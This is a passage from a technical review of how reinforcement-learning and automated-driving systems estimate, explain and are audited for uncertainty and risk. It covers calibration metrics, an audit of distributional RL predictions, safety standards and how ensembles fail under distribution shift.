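Correct Shapley values can still mislead. Suppose a camera and a radar both report whether the lane is clear. Whichever sensor the method reveals first removes all of the observational uncertainty, which is 25, and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 12.5. Losing the camera would not change the uncertainty as long as the radar worked, but an engineer might conclude from the Shapley value that it would raise the uncertainty by 12.5.

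### How accurate the explanations were

Farhadyar and colleagues tested EXPOSURE on tic-tac-toe and on Minesweeper with a 4 × 4 board and three mines. These games are small enough to calculate exact Shapley values. The table shows the rank correlation between estimated and exact values in tic-tac-toe, where 1 means the method put the cells in the correct order of importance. The figures in brackets are for whichever alternative did better, a separate imitation network or an agent trained on masked inputs but without a belief.

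| Quantity explained | Random opponent | Nearly perfect opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 0.67 (0.66) | 0.67 (0.49) |
| Observational uncertainty | 0.64 (0.53) | 0.42 (0.23) |
| Inherent uncertainty | 0.69 (0.57) | 0.85 (0.65) |
| Belief entropy | 0.76 (not available) | 0.56 (not available) |

In Minesweeper, the correlations were 0.80 for the expected return, 0.82 for inherent uncertainty and 0.59 for belief entropy. EXPOSURE beat both alternatives on every quantity they shared, but a correlation of 0.42 still leaves many cells in the wrong order. Rank correlation also doesn't measure size, so a method that made every contribution ten times too large could still score 1.

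The exact values for the return and its variance start from the agent's own predictions with nothing masked. A high correlation therefore means the explanation is faithful to the agent, but the agent's variance could still be wrong. Farhadyar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test calibration.

The method also does not cover epistemic uncertainty. If the truck's agent were wrongly confident about a car at 23 m/s, EXPOSURE could faithfully attribute this confidence to the car's position and the clear view. The explanation would not show that the agent had never encountered such a speed.

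The word "inherent" can also be misleading. Uncertainty about a car behind a real obstacle counts as inherent, like uncertainty about the mines in Minesweeper, even though the truck can reduce it by creeping forward.

Larger observations are a practical obstacle because the number of possible groups of visible features doubles with each added feature. Nine cells have 512 groups, 16 cells have 65,536, and 30 features would have over a billion. A camera image has far more features than that. Faster approximations exist, but engineers would have to check their faithfulness without exact values to compare them with.

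### Why an action is forbidden

A *shield* is a safety filter that works from a list of the actions allowed in each state. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025) explain the shield's decisions but not the policy's. They calculate each action's risk from a model of the environment that gives the probability of every change of state. An action's risk is the probability of a later safety violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a limit.

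The explanation has three levels. Suppose a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle at position 7, and a person asks why the vehicle may not keep its speed:

1. A decision tree classifies the situation as critical, meaning that only some actions are safe, because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 m away.
2. A second tree shows that braking is the only safe action because the distance is below 5 m.
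3. A tree of possible futures shows that keeping the same speed would bring the vehicle to position 5, from which even braking would end in a collision.

When outcomes are random, the third level adds up the probabilities of the most likely bad futures until the total exceeds the limit. In a grid world with a slippery surface, the limit was 7.5%, and the tree contained paths into a hole with a combined probability of 8%. These paths give a clear reason for blocking the action, and anyone can check the sum.

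For a simulated three-lane highway, the shield was a table with 232,216 entries. A single tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes, whereas the first-level tree had 57 and the second-level trees averaged 45. In simpler settings, using two levels saved little or nothing. Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by tree size and did not test the trees on people.

The first-level tree classifies every state exactly as the shield does. But the method assumes that the model of the environment is correct. If the true chance of slipping were twice as high as in the model, the tree would still match the shield, and both would underestimate the danger.

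Learned risk estimates do not require such a model, but they make faithfulness harder to achieve. *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) trains two value functions for an existing policy, one for task progress and one for the risk of violating a safety rule. It groups similar states and draws a graph whose arrows show the agent's usual action in each group. If the agent has a separate safety policy, the graph also labels each arrow as a task decision or a safety decision.

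The graph predicted 63.4% of the actions of an agent navigating a simulated space with obstacles, but only 32% to 34% for three agents with added safety training or a safety policy. The average error of the graph's risk values ranged from 33% to 63%, depending on the agent. The paper's introduction gives the error as below 33.5%, but this was true in only one of the five cases tested.

Shefin and colleagues also showed explanations to 270 people and asked them what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would succeed. For agents with a safety mechanism, people answered 77.4% of the questions correctly with the full explanation and 73.7% with a graph that lacked the task and risk values. For agents without one, they answered 60.4% correctly with either version, so the values added little to the graph.

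For one agent, the graph predicted only 31.7% of its actions, yet people who saw the full explanation answered 78.9% of the questions about the agent correctly. They had also watched videos of agents succeeding and failing, which may explain some of their correct answers. Answers to broad questions such as "will it reach the goal?" do not show whether an explanation is right about individual actions.

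### Why one action and not another

*RAISE* (2026) explains a decision by comparing the chosen action with an alternative that the user names. The method works only if designers have divided the reward into meaningful parts, such as safety and speed. It trains a separate value function for each part, together with an adversary that disturbs the agent's actions in the most harmful way it can find. It then compares the two actions part by part under the same disturbance.

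Suppose a truck chooses "stop" over "go", with the following values:

| Part of the reward | Stop | Go, with disturbance | Go, without disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | −0.1 | −5 | −1 |
| Delay | −3 | −1 | −1 |

With the disturbance, stopping gains 4.9 on collisions and loses 2 on delay, so the explanation is that the truck stopped to avoid a collision. Without it, stopping gains only 0.9 on collisions and still loses 2 on delay, so "go" would be the better action. For simplicity, this example assumes that the disturbance does not affect "stop". Comparing the two cases shows whether allowing for the disturbance changed the decision. The Shapley values in EXPOSURE do not show this.

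In a simulated world with two cliffs, leaving out the disturbance changed the explanation in three of five states and eliminated it in two of those three. In a cliffside state that the agent had probably not visited in training, the method gave reaching the goal as the reason instead of avoiding the cliff. The paper describes this as a possible error but also gives a reading in which it is correct. In 35% to 45% of states, the method gave no explanation because it rated the alternative higher than the chosen action, though most of these cases were near-ties.

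The researchers judged the explanations mainly by whether they fitted the design of the environment and human intuition, which tests plausibility. A faithful explanation would fail this test if the policy had learned something its designers did not intend, which is when engineers need a faithful explanation.

### What people do with an uncertainty display

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it helps people decide when to rely on the system. Evaluations therefore need to measure both errors that *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes: over-reliance, in which a person trusts a machine with a task it cannot perform, and under-reliance, in which a person does not trust it with a task it can.

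Suppose an automated car misjudges 10 of 100 situations. Without an uncertainty display, the driver takes over in 5 of those 10 and needlessly in 5 others. With the display, these numbers rise to 9 and 45. The driver's share of correct decisions falls from 90% to 54%, but if a missed failure is weighted 20 times as heavily as a needless takeover, the weighted total of errors also falls, from 105 to 65. Trust ratings would not measure either change.

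Several driving-simulator experiments did measure behaviour. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, drivers who saw a symbol for uncertainty had more time left before a collision when the automation failed, and they trusted the automation more. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) cites an experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which abstract bars made drivers take control sooner but trust the automation less. Both displays seem to have helped drivers intervene in time. The 2026 paper also cites a warning that abstract displays can obscure the source of the uncertainty.

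*Automation transparency* (Kunze et al., 2019) found that displaying uncertainty helped people adjust their trust before critical situations and take over more safely, but also increased their workload and interfered with other tasks. Attention may be the main difficulty. In *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (Gerber, Schroeter et al., 2024), adding an uncertainty display alone made drivers monitor the road less well. Interrupting their other activity improved monitoring, and combining interruptions with the display improved it further.

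Other studies rely mostly on what people report. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025), in *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, tested an early uncertainty alert online with 60 people, who felt better prepared and better understood the reason for the takeover. Jansen, Colley and colleagues had 50 people watch driving videos with uncertainty displays over three days and measured perceived safety, trust and workload. People watching a video cannot take over, so such studies do not show whether reliance became more appropriate.

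*Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested how pedestrians respond to a car that communicates its confidence. The study placed 26 people aged 18 to 34 in a virtual street at night. An approaching car either displayed "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of 90% or 20%, or expressed its confidence through smooth or erratic braking. The participants preferred the percentages, and higher confidence made them view the car more favourably. However, the percentages were invented and the car always stopped, so the experiment could not test whether people would avoid a car that was about to make a mistake.

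The 20% display is also ambiguous. A pedestrian might think the car has a 20% chance of stopping, when a cautious car would stop because it was unsure. *Navigating uncertainty* (Cooke, Lingam et al., 2026) describes a broader gap between the mathematical uncertainty that robots calculate and the uncertainty that people experience. For someone about to cross, a forecast of what the car will do is probably more useful than its confidence that it has detected them.

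### Evidence from robots

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) reports the experiment closest to reinforcement learning. In it, 155 people recruited online guided a simulated robot through a grid with craters, and could steer it or let it drive itself. The robot planned its policy using a known model instead of learning it by trial and error, but it had states, actions and rewards like a reinforcement-learning agent.

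Before each task, the software simulated 100 runs and compared the rewards above zero with those below. It then displayed a rating of the robot's confidence, from "very bad" to "very good". The printed formula covers only half of this scale, so the software presumably used a different formula. Some participants received random ratings instead, and everyone also did some tasks without a rating.

Teams failed significantly less often with calculated ratings than with none, although participants also abandoned more tasks. Participants' stated trust in the robot hardly changed. They steered more themselves when the rating was low and let the robot drive more when it was high, which suggests that they relied on it more appropriately. But they also tended to follow random ratings. The ratings came without an explanation, so participants had little way to tell a good one from a bad one before the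 robot moved.

A rating given before a task can also become outdated as conditions change. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) studied assessments that the robot repeats during a task.

No published experiment appears to have had people use a trained reinforcement-learning agent's own uncertainty estimate to decide whether to intervene. Participants in the xSRL studies saw risk values from such agents, but they only answered questions and did not control anything. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) had people compare a grid-world agent's policy before and after their feedback, which concerns improvement, not uncertainty. An experiment on reliance would need to include some wrong estimates and compare people who see only the number with people who also see its cause. Otherwise it could not show whether explanations help people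 reject a bad estimate or merely make them more willing to follow it.

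## Testing whether the estimates are right

A faithful explanation of a wrong estimate is still misleading, so engineers also have to test the estimates themselves. Most tests compare predicted probabilities with outcomes over many cases and report an average. That average can look good even if the estimates are wrong for the few decisions that depend on them. Reliable estimates for one component also do not establish that the whole vehicle is safe.

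### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

A *reliability diagram* is a graph for checking calibration. To draw one for a perception monitor, engineers sort past cases into bins by the stated probability of error, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. For each bin, they plot the average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of cases in which an error occurred on the vertical axis. The points for a calibrated monitor lie on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal mean that errors are more common than stated, so the monitor is overconfident.

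*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between the points and the diagonal:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |stated_b − observed_b|, summed over all bins b

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a monitor assigns a risk of 0.5% to 800 cases, and 1% of them are wrong. It assigns a risk of 10.5% to another 200 cases, and 21% of those are wrong. The calibration error is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 10.5 = 2.5 percentage points.

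Calibration error depends on how the estimates are grouped into bins. Suppose a monitor estimates a 1% chance of error in situations where errors occur 9% of the time. In an equal number of situations, it estimates 9% where errors occur 1% of the time. If both groups fall into a 0–10% bin, the average estimate and the observed error rate are both 5%, so the calibration error is zero even though the monitor ranks the two groups in the wrong order. Narrower bins would reveal this, but they contain fewer cases, so chance affects their observed rates more. With 100 cases in a bin and a true error rate of 5%, chance typically moves the observed rate by about 2 points, so even a perfectly calibrated monitor will have some calibration error in a real test.

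For a continuous quantity, such as a car's position, the diagram compares each stated quantile with the share of outcomes below it. The curve that Malik and colleagues used to correct dynamics models contains the same information.

### The Brier score and its three parts

A monitor that always states a 5% risk, when errors run at 5%, has no calibration error, yet it is useless for choosing between situations. The Brier score, a mean squared error, does penalise this. It has three parts:

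Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability

Variance is p(1 − p), where p is the overall error rate, so it depends only on the component being monitored. Resolution measures how well the monitor separates situations with different error rates. It is the average squared difference between the error rate in each group and the overall rate. Unreliability measures poor calibration and is the average squared difference between stated and observed error rates.

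Suppose 80% of cases are easy, and a detector is wrong in 1% of easy cases and 21% of hard ones. The overall error rate is 5% and the variance is 0.0475. The table compares three monitors for this detector.

| Stated risk, easy and hard cases | Calibration error | Resolution | Unreliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| 1% and 21% | 0 | 0.0064 | 0 | 0.0411 |
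| 0.5% and 10.5% | 2.5 points | 0.0064 | 0.0022 | 0.0433 |

The last monitor's estimates are half the true risk, yet its Brier score is better than that of the monitor that always estimates 5%. Which monitor is better depends on the use. The last one ranks situations correctly, but a vehicle that used it and braked only when the estimated risk exceeded 15% would never brake for a hard case.

The three parts also clarify the traffic-sign results of Groß and colleagues. Voting over several images reduced the variance from 0.0726 to 0.0526 because the answers became more accurate. But the old uncertainty estimates fitted the voted answers less well, and their resolution fell from 0.0075 to 0.0039. The wrapper with the additional time-series factors raised resolution to 0.0180. Unreliability stayed near 0.001 throughout, so the new wrapper was better at separating situations with different error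 rates, while its calibration was about the same.

The same experiment shows the danger of relying on the Brier score alone. Multiplying the error probabilities of successive images gave a better (lower) score than always using the highest probability, 0.0490 compared with 0.0588, even though multiplication was the most overconfident method in the experiment. Groß and colleagues therefore report overconfidence separately.

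### An audit of predicted risks

All these measures average over many cases, including those in which no decision depends on the estimate. In July 2026, Prasad published an audit of distributional reinforcement learning that concentrated on states where the predicted distributions would change a decision. The audit takes the two actions with the highest average returns and calculates

excess = average gap between matching quantiles − difference between the averages

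Suppose action A always returns 5, while action B returns 0 in the worse half of outcomes and 11 in the better half. The gaps between them are 5 and 6, which average 5.5. The average returns are 5 and 5.5, which differ by 0.5, so the excess is 5.5 − 0.5 = 5. An agent that maximises the average would choose B, and a cautious one would choose A. If B returned 6 and 8 instead, it would be better in both halves, so the excess would be zero and both agents would choose B. A positive excess therefore means the agent predicts a trade-off between the two actions.

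Video games allow a direct test of such predictions because a program can save the game and replay it from the same point. The audit has four steps:

1. Let a trained agent play, collect 2,000 different states and rank them by predicted excess.
2. Select 49 of them, from the very top of the ranking to the bottom half.
3. For each of the two actions, restart the game 2,000 times from saved copies of the state, force that action, and let the agent play on.
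4. Compare the excess in the actual returns with the predicted excess.

Prasad counts a prediction as refuted if it is too large to be consistent with the actual returns at 95% confidence. A trade-off counts as confirmed if the two actions' returns differ from each other more than two random halves of a single action's returns do.

The audit covered 33 training runs on three games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. The agents used three standard algorithms. One of them, IQN, takes the fraction τ as an input, as the truck's network does. The table shows how many of the strongest predictions (the top 2% of each ranking) the audit refuted.

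| Algorithm | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% |

The audit did not confirm a trade-off in any of the 1,617 states tested in these runs. Weaker predictions were refuted less often, but partly because a small prediction is hard to disprove. Prasad also shuffled the QR-DQN agents' predictions among the tested states. Of the strongest predictions, 81% were false when shuffled, compared with 79% of the real ones, so the agents were no better than chance at choosing the states for their strongest predictions.

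Some of the errors are easy to see. In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to keep a ball in play. In several of the tested states, the ball was already lost, and all 2,000 replays ended with the same return whatever the agent did. The agent still predicted a trade-off between its two actions.

An audit that confirms nothing might be too strict, so Prasad ran it on a game with known risks. At each of ten steps along a corridor, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and a gamble with the same average. The size of the gamble is visible and varies from column to column. The audit confirmed a trade-off in 143 of 147 states, and the remaining four had no gamble to detect. In a version with much smaller gambles, it confirmed 96% to 100% of the real trade-offs at each gamble size. The agents' predictions were also good here, with a correlation of about 0.9 between predicted and actual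 excess. The algorithm can therefore learn real risks, at least when they are this easy to see.

### Acting on the predictions

The audit also tested whether the predictions lead to safer choices. It used the replays to find states where one action clearly had a better average over its worst 10% of outcomes, and checked how often the agent's predictions identified that action. The table gives QR-DQN's results in the states with the strongest predicted trade-offs.

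| Game | States | Safer action chosen, using predicted risk | Safer action chosen, ignoring risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 27 | 81% | 44% |
| Seaquest | 35 | 34% | 63% |
| Asterix | 27 | 52% | 48% |

Using the predicted risk helped considerably in Breakout and hurt in Seaquest. The Breakout result is compatible with the predictions having been refuted, because an action that is better overall usually also has better worst outcomes, with no trade-off between the two. The samples are small, but the other algorithms were no more dependable. With C51, ignoring risk was better in all three games. Prasad found no sign by which a user could tell in advance whether the advice was good.

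Several repairs failed. Training on the worst 25% of outcomes left 88% to 98% of the strongest predictions false. An ensemble of five networks reduced the share of false predictions from 95% to 81% in Breakout and from 95% to 57% in Asterix, but hardly changed it in Seaquest. The ensemble also produced the only confirmed trade-offs in these games, eight in Breakout. Recalibration worked in the corridor, but in the MinAtar games it removed false predictions only by shrinking the strongest ones to 12% to 22% of their size. The corrected predictions passed the test, but they contained no useful information about risk because the agent no longer predicted any real trade-off.

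Two earlier versions of the audit were wrong, in opposite directions. In the first, copying the game also copied its random-number generator, so every replay of a saved state had the same future. This made every predicted risk seem false, and Prasad noticed the fault only because a game with random events had become predictable. The second version used 200 replays and a fixed threshold of 0.05, and it confirmed two thirds of the predictions, but all of these confirmations were noise. Two samples of 200 returns from the same action can differ by an excess of 0.22 through chance alone. Ten times as many replays reduce this by a factor of √10, to about 0.07, so the final version uses 2,000 and compares each state with its own level of noise. Anyone who tests a driving agent by restarting a simulator could make either mistake.

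### Why the truck could still have fewer collisions

Prasad's audit and the driving simulations measured different things, which may be why their results seem to conflict. Prasad checked whether a predicted difference in risk between two actions was real. Hoel and colleagues used the same kind of estimate to change how the truck's agent trained or when it stopped, and this reduced collisions at the intersection. Counting collisions does not test whether any predicted distribution was correct. Prasad cites the simulations as an example of how people use return distributions but did not audit the truck's agents.

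Estimates that raise mostly false alarms can still prevent collisions if a false alarm only causes a delay. Suppose 10 of 100 approaches are dangerous, and the truck stops in 9 of them and in 36 of the other 90. Four fifths of its stops are unnecessary, but it stops in 90% of the dangerous approaches. Crossings took longer with a limit on variance, which is consistent with some unnecessary stops. In the audit, by contrast, a false prediction can make the agent choose the worse of two actions.

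Risk may also be easier to learn at the intersection. Collisions have a large effect on the return, and cars keep emerging from behind the same obstacles, so the intersection resembles the corridor more than the MinAtar games, where the audit found no real trade-offs for the agents to learn.

Both results can therefore hold, but fewer collisions do not prove that "high variance due to chance" is the correct reason when the truck logs it for a stop. To test that, engineers could restart the simulator from the moments when the truck stopped, force "go" many times, and compare the actual returns with the predicted distribution. They could also compare the truck with one that stops equally often but at random moments. If both had the same number of collisions, the benefit would come from stopping often rather than from the estimates.

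### An interval around the return

Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, use conformal prediction to correct an agent's predicted returns. The obstacle is that conformal prediction needs past errors, but a recording that stops after 30 steps does not contain the full return. They therefore add up k recorded rewards and fill in the rest with Z, a random draw from the learned distribution for the state reached at that point:

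G = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏZ

If γ is 0.8, the two recorded rewards are 1 and 2, and the draw is 6, the result is 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.8² × 6 = 6.44. If the agent predicted an average return of 5, the error is 1.44.

Because neighbouring points in the same run resemble each other, the method collects such errors from randomly chosen points in the recordings, favouring states that are likely in the new runs. As in split conformal prediction, these errors set the width of an interval around the predicted return. In the main experiments, the method repeats the random choice 50 times and combines the intervals. The recordings can come from a different policy, in which case the method gives more weight to stretches where the new policy would probably have acted the same way.

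In two small artificial environments, coverage stayed close to 90%, while intervals taken directly from the learned quantiles contained the true return too rarely. The guarantee is much weaker than these results. With unlimited calibration data, coverage is at least

1 − α − w − √(2LγᵏD)

where w reflects errors in the weights, L is the highest density of the true return distribution, and D is the expected value of the largest distance between the learned and true distributions in any state. Suppose the weights are perfect, L is 0.2 (as for a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2), D is 0.5 and γ is 0.8. For a 90% target, the formula guarantees only 50% coverage with one recorded reward and 64% with five.

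Using more recorded rewards reduces reliance on the learned distribution but makes the intervals longer. At the truck's γ of 0.95, that distribution would still have a weight of 0.77 after five steps, compared with 0.33 in these experiments. Reducing the weight to the same level would take 22 steps.

These intervals would not solve the problem the audit found. In the version Gan and colleagues tested, the interval has the same width in every state, so it cannot be used to tell a risky state from a safe one. A 90% interval can also leave out every collision if collisions occur in fewer than 10% of runs. The interval is a useful check on a policy's typical return, but for a vehicle the rare bad returns matter more.

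### Estimating how often a policy fails

Engineers can also estimate a policy's failure rate without using the policy's own uncertainty estimates. An early example is *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which an underwater robot had to dock in a cage without hitting it.

Because its sensors are noisy, the robot's true starting position could be anywhere in a small range around the measured one. For each such range, the method calculates a region that contains every position the robot could reach at each later step. If any region overlaps the walls of the cage, the whole starting range counts as unsafe. The method then weights the results by how often missions begin in each range:

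probability of failure = Σ G(Cᵢ) × (1 − P(safe from Cᵢ))

G(Cᵢ) is the probability that a mission starts in range Cᵢ. If 90% of missions start in ranges that pass the check and 10% in ranges that fail it, the estimated failure probability is 10%.

Dong and colleagues tested 500 starting states with data from a real water tank. Their estimate was more pessimistic than one from simulated individual paths, because a single possible collision makes a whole range count as unsafe. The software they started from accumulated errors so quickly that almost every range seemed unsafe. Their improved version calculated tighter regions and reduced the average computing time from 128.5 to 6.7 seconds. Using it, they rated the policy as fairly unreliable, which they attribute to training that rewarded fast docking but not safety.

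The calculation requires a complete model of the robot's movements and surroundings, which is rarely available in traffic. The 2026 conformal reachability method of Ma and colleagues avoids this requirement by learning the model from data. The number of starting states also limits what such a test can prove. If all 500 randomly chosen states had been safe, the true share of unsafe ones could still have been up to 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

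### From one component to the whole system

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) starts with the safety target for an entire aircraft function. Its example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The system uses a neural network to detect the sign in a series of camera images.

Losing the warning without the crew noticing counts as a minor failure, which may happen at most once in 1,000 flight hours. Engineers divide this allowance among the possible causes with a *fault tree*, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure. In this fault tree, missed signs may cause a failure in at most 4 of 10,000 flights. An average flight passes two signs, so the limit for each sign is 2 in 10,000. Pai then derives how many images have to show the sign before the system confirms it, and how often the network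 may miss it in a single image.

The system has 12 images of each sign. Suppose the network misses the sign in 10% of images, independently. If the system needs 6 detections, it will miss roughly 0.5 signs in 10,000, well within the allowance. If it needs 7, it will miss about 5 in 10,000, which is too many. However, requiring 6 detections makes false warnings more likely than requiring 7.

Independence is a doubtful assumption here. If a dirty lens spoiled all 12 images in one approach out of 1,000, the system would miss 10 signs in 10,000 from this cause alone, five times the number allowed. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) makes the same objection to fault trees in general, because their calculations assume that basic failures are independent, and failures with a common cause are not.

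The estimated error rate is uncertain. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that estimating the failure rate of a reliable component takes a lot of data, so a safety analysis has to include the uncertainty of the estimate. To demonstrate a rate of 2 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, engineers would need about 15,000 approaches with no missed signs.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, provide evidence for such an analysis in a form that people can read. Their monitor groups driving conditions around typical examples, such as a clear day on a city street with a certain image contrast. It calculates an error rate for each group and adds a margin for limited data:

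margin = z√(e(1 − e)/n)

Here e is the observed error rate, n is the number of cases and z depends on the confidence level. The formula fails when a group has no observed errors, which is when engineers most need it. For a group of 10 cases without an error, the margin is zero, so the group appears perfectly safe. The exact formula for uncertainty wrappers would give an upper bound of 26% on the error rate at 95% confidence.

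A safety analysis can also continue while the vehicle is driving. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) uses a hazard analysis and a fault tree to identify the conditions that matter for an automated parking system. It combines these conditions with the uncertainty of the system's object detector in a *Bayesian network*, a model of how the probabilities of linked events depend on each other. As conditions change, the network updates the detector's expected performance and the variance of that estimate.

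*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* does something similar for a simulated platoon, a line of vehicles that follow each other closely. SafeML flags a traffic-sign image as unfamiliar, and the flag enters a Bayesian network together with speed and distance. In one comparison where speed and distance were acceptable, the flag raised the probability of "critical ML failure" from 4% to 54%, enough to switch the platoon to a simpler form of control. An engineer can trace the switch to the flag. However, the experiment concentrated on signs that the classifier had misread, so it gives no useful false-alarm rate. It also did not compare the 54% with how often such failures occurred, so the network's output would still need a calibration test.

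The safety argument for a reinforcement-learning agent also has to cover accidents that an uncertainty estimate cannot predict. In *Towards Safety Assurance of Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schmoeller Roza, Hadwiger and colleagues tested a learned warehouse vehicle in about 70 simulated runs with unfamiliar obstacles. Uncertainty was high in some of the crashes and low in others. In the low-uncertainty crashes, the vehicle may have hit a wall, for instance, or had too little training to avoid obstacles in general. They conclude that engineers should identify which crashes a monitor is supposed to prevent and deal with the rest by other means. They also call for a precise description of the intended operating conditions, and for enough experiments to reach high statistical confidence within them.

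### What standards ask for

DIN SPEC 92005, the German specification that uses uncertainty wrappers as an example, sets out requirements and recommendations for uncertainty estimates under twelve headings, including sources of uncertainty, awareness of the situation, statistical confidence and integration into the system. Calibration and overconfidence have separate headings, which makes sense because an overconfident estimate is usually more dangerous than an overcautious one. The specification also separates understanding the results from understanding the method that produced them.

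An annex lists calibration measures and includes reliability diagrams for categories and continuous quantities. Prasad recommends testing estimates at the decisions that depend on them, but none of the headings is specifically about this. Reinforcement learning appears in a short section on applications, but the two detailed examples are a drone landing and traffic-sign recognition.

An international counterpart is in preparation. BSI's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems* proposes a similar structure for it and argues that existing AI standards, including those on functional safety and neural network robustness, do not consider uncertainty in detail. ISO/IEC listed the project as a planned technical specification, TS 25223, in August 2024.

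Industry standards address the problem through system safety. Schmoeller Roza and colleagues cite criticism that ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, fits machine learning poorly. One work they cite favors ISO/PAS 21448, which covers hazards that arise even when no part has broken. In aviation, engineers traditionally assign failure probabilities to hardware but not to software, for which they rely on a strict development process. Pai expects regulators to require numerical targets for learned components as well, but found that the guidance available in 2025 did not explain how to derive a network's permitted error rate from the aircraft's safety target.

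## When operating conditions change

An error rate measured in testing applies only under the conditions of the test. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or calibrated under and those it now operates in. No uncertainty estimate responds to every kind of shift, and some respond more strongly to harmless changes than to dangerous ones. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulation.

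### What can change

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, divide an agent's interaction with the world into five parts that can change separately. The table gives an example of each for a vehicle.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Starting states | A car trained on motorways begins a trip in a town with roundabouts |
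| Observations | A knock turns the camera, so the same road produces a different image |
| Dynamics | On ice, the same braking command removes less speed |
| Rewards | The operator now cares more about delay than the training reward did |
| Policy implementation | Engineers compress the network to fit the car's computer, which alters some actions |

To compare the effects, they trained agents with three standard algorithms to reach a goal in a grid world. After 250 episodes, they changed one part of the setup and let learning continue. They either moved the starting position, shifted the agent's view by one cell, made the obstacles move, rescaled the rewards or rounded the network's outputs. The table shows success rates for the 50 episodes before the change and the 150 after it, averaged over five training runs.

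| | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 96% | 81% | 73% |
| New starting states | 55% | 72% | 59% |
| Shifted observations | 44% | 56% | 76% |
| New dynamics | 80% | 59% | 46% |
| New rewards | 75% | 63% | 68% |
| Rounded outputs | 87% | 82% | 81% |

Moving obstacles did the most harm to PPO but relatively little to DQN, while a shifted view did the reverse. Some of PPO's figures rose after the change because it was still improving, but agents that met no change did better still. Testing robustness to one kind of change therefore gives poor evidence about robustness to others.

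A new reward does not change the behavior of a vehicle whose policy no longer learns, because the policy does not receive the reward as an input. However, the vehicle's learned Q-values and return distributions still estimate returns under the old reward.

Wibowo and colleagues also compiled results from published benchmarks. In CARLA, the agent with the best training score, about 92, scored 45 in the hardest weather and 13 on unfamiliar road layouts. Six of seven methods lost more than 80% of their training score on the new layouts. The seventh lost 58%, but it had scored only 38 in training. For a simulated running robot, sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 cut the return by 84%, while action noise of the same size cut it by 34%. Noise of the same size is not necessarily equally severe for sensors and actions, so this does not prove that sensor faults are generally worse.

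### Networks that agree and are wrong

The truck's ensemble detected unusually fast cars because speed was one of its inputs. Ice can be harder to detect, since an icy road may look like a wet one. If the truck can brake at only 1 m/s² on ice instead of 3 m/s², its stopping distance from 15 m/s increases from 37.5 m to 112.5 m. Networks that receive only positions and speeds still get familiar inputs on ice, so they are likely to agree on the usual prediction.

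In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) found this kind of failure in a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block. Three networks predicted the next camera image, in compressed form, from the last three images and the robot's action. The researchers changed the conditions partway through a run and compared the result with the same run without the change.

On a slippery floor, the error in the block's predicted position nearly tripled, but disagreement between the networks fell by 23%. An alarm that went off in 5% of ordinary runs went off in only 2% of slippery ones. A change in lighting had no effect on how the block moved, but it raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did, so a robot that relied on this signal would be more likely to stop for a change in lighting than for a slippery floor.

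The cause lies in the training data. Friction never varied, and the block normally moved only while the robot was pushing it. The current image and the action were therefore almost enough to predict the next image, and the networks could predict it well without learning from how the block had been moving. To check this, Khan and Šiljak replaced the two older images with copies of the current one, which removed every sign of motion. On the slippery floor, this changed the prediction error by less than 3%. A separate classifier could often distinguish slippery runs from normal ones, so the images did contain useful information. Khan and Šiljak therefore expect that a more varied ensemble would not help unless its members used the motion, though they have not tested this.

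The experiment covers one task, and the three networks had far less training than the published model they copied, but that model also ignored motion. Disagreement among the networks was also useful in familiar conditions, where it ranked errors fairly well one step ahead (rank correlation 0.56), but the correlation fell to 0.22 at fifteen steps.

Networks can agree even when their predictions get worse. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that networks for graph-structured data learned almost the same function from different random starting points, and kept agreeing under a shift that increased their errors. Khan and Šiljak also cite work by Berger and colleagues on agents that plan by imagining future states. The imagined paths drifted back towards familiar states, where the networks agreed, and away from what would really happen.

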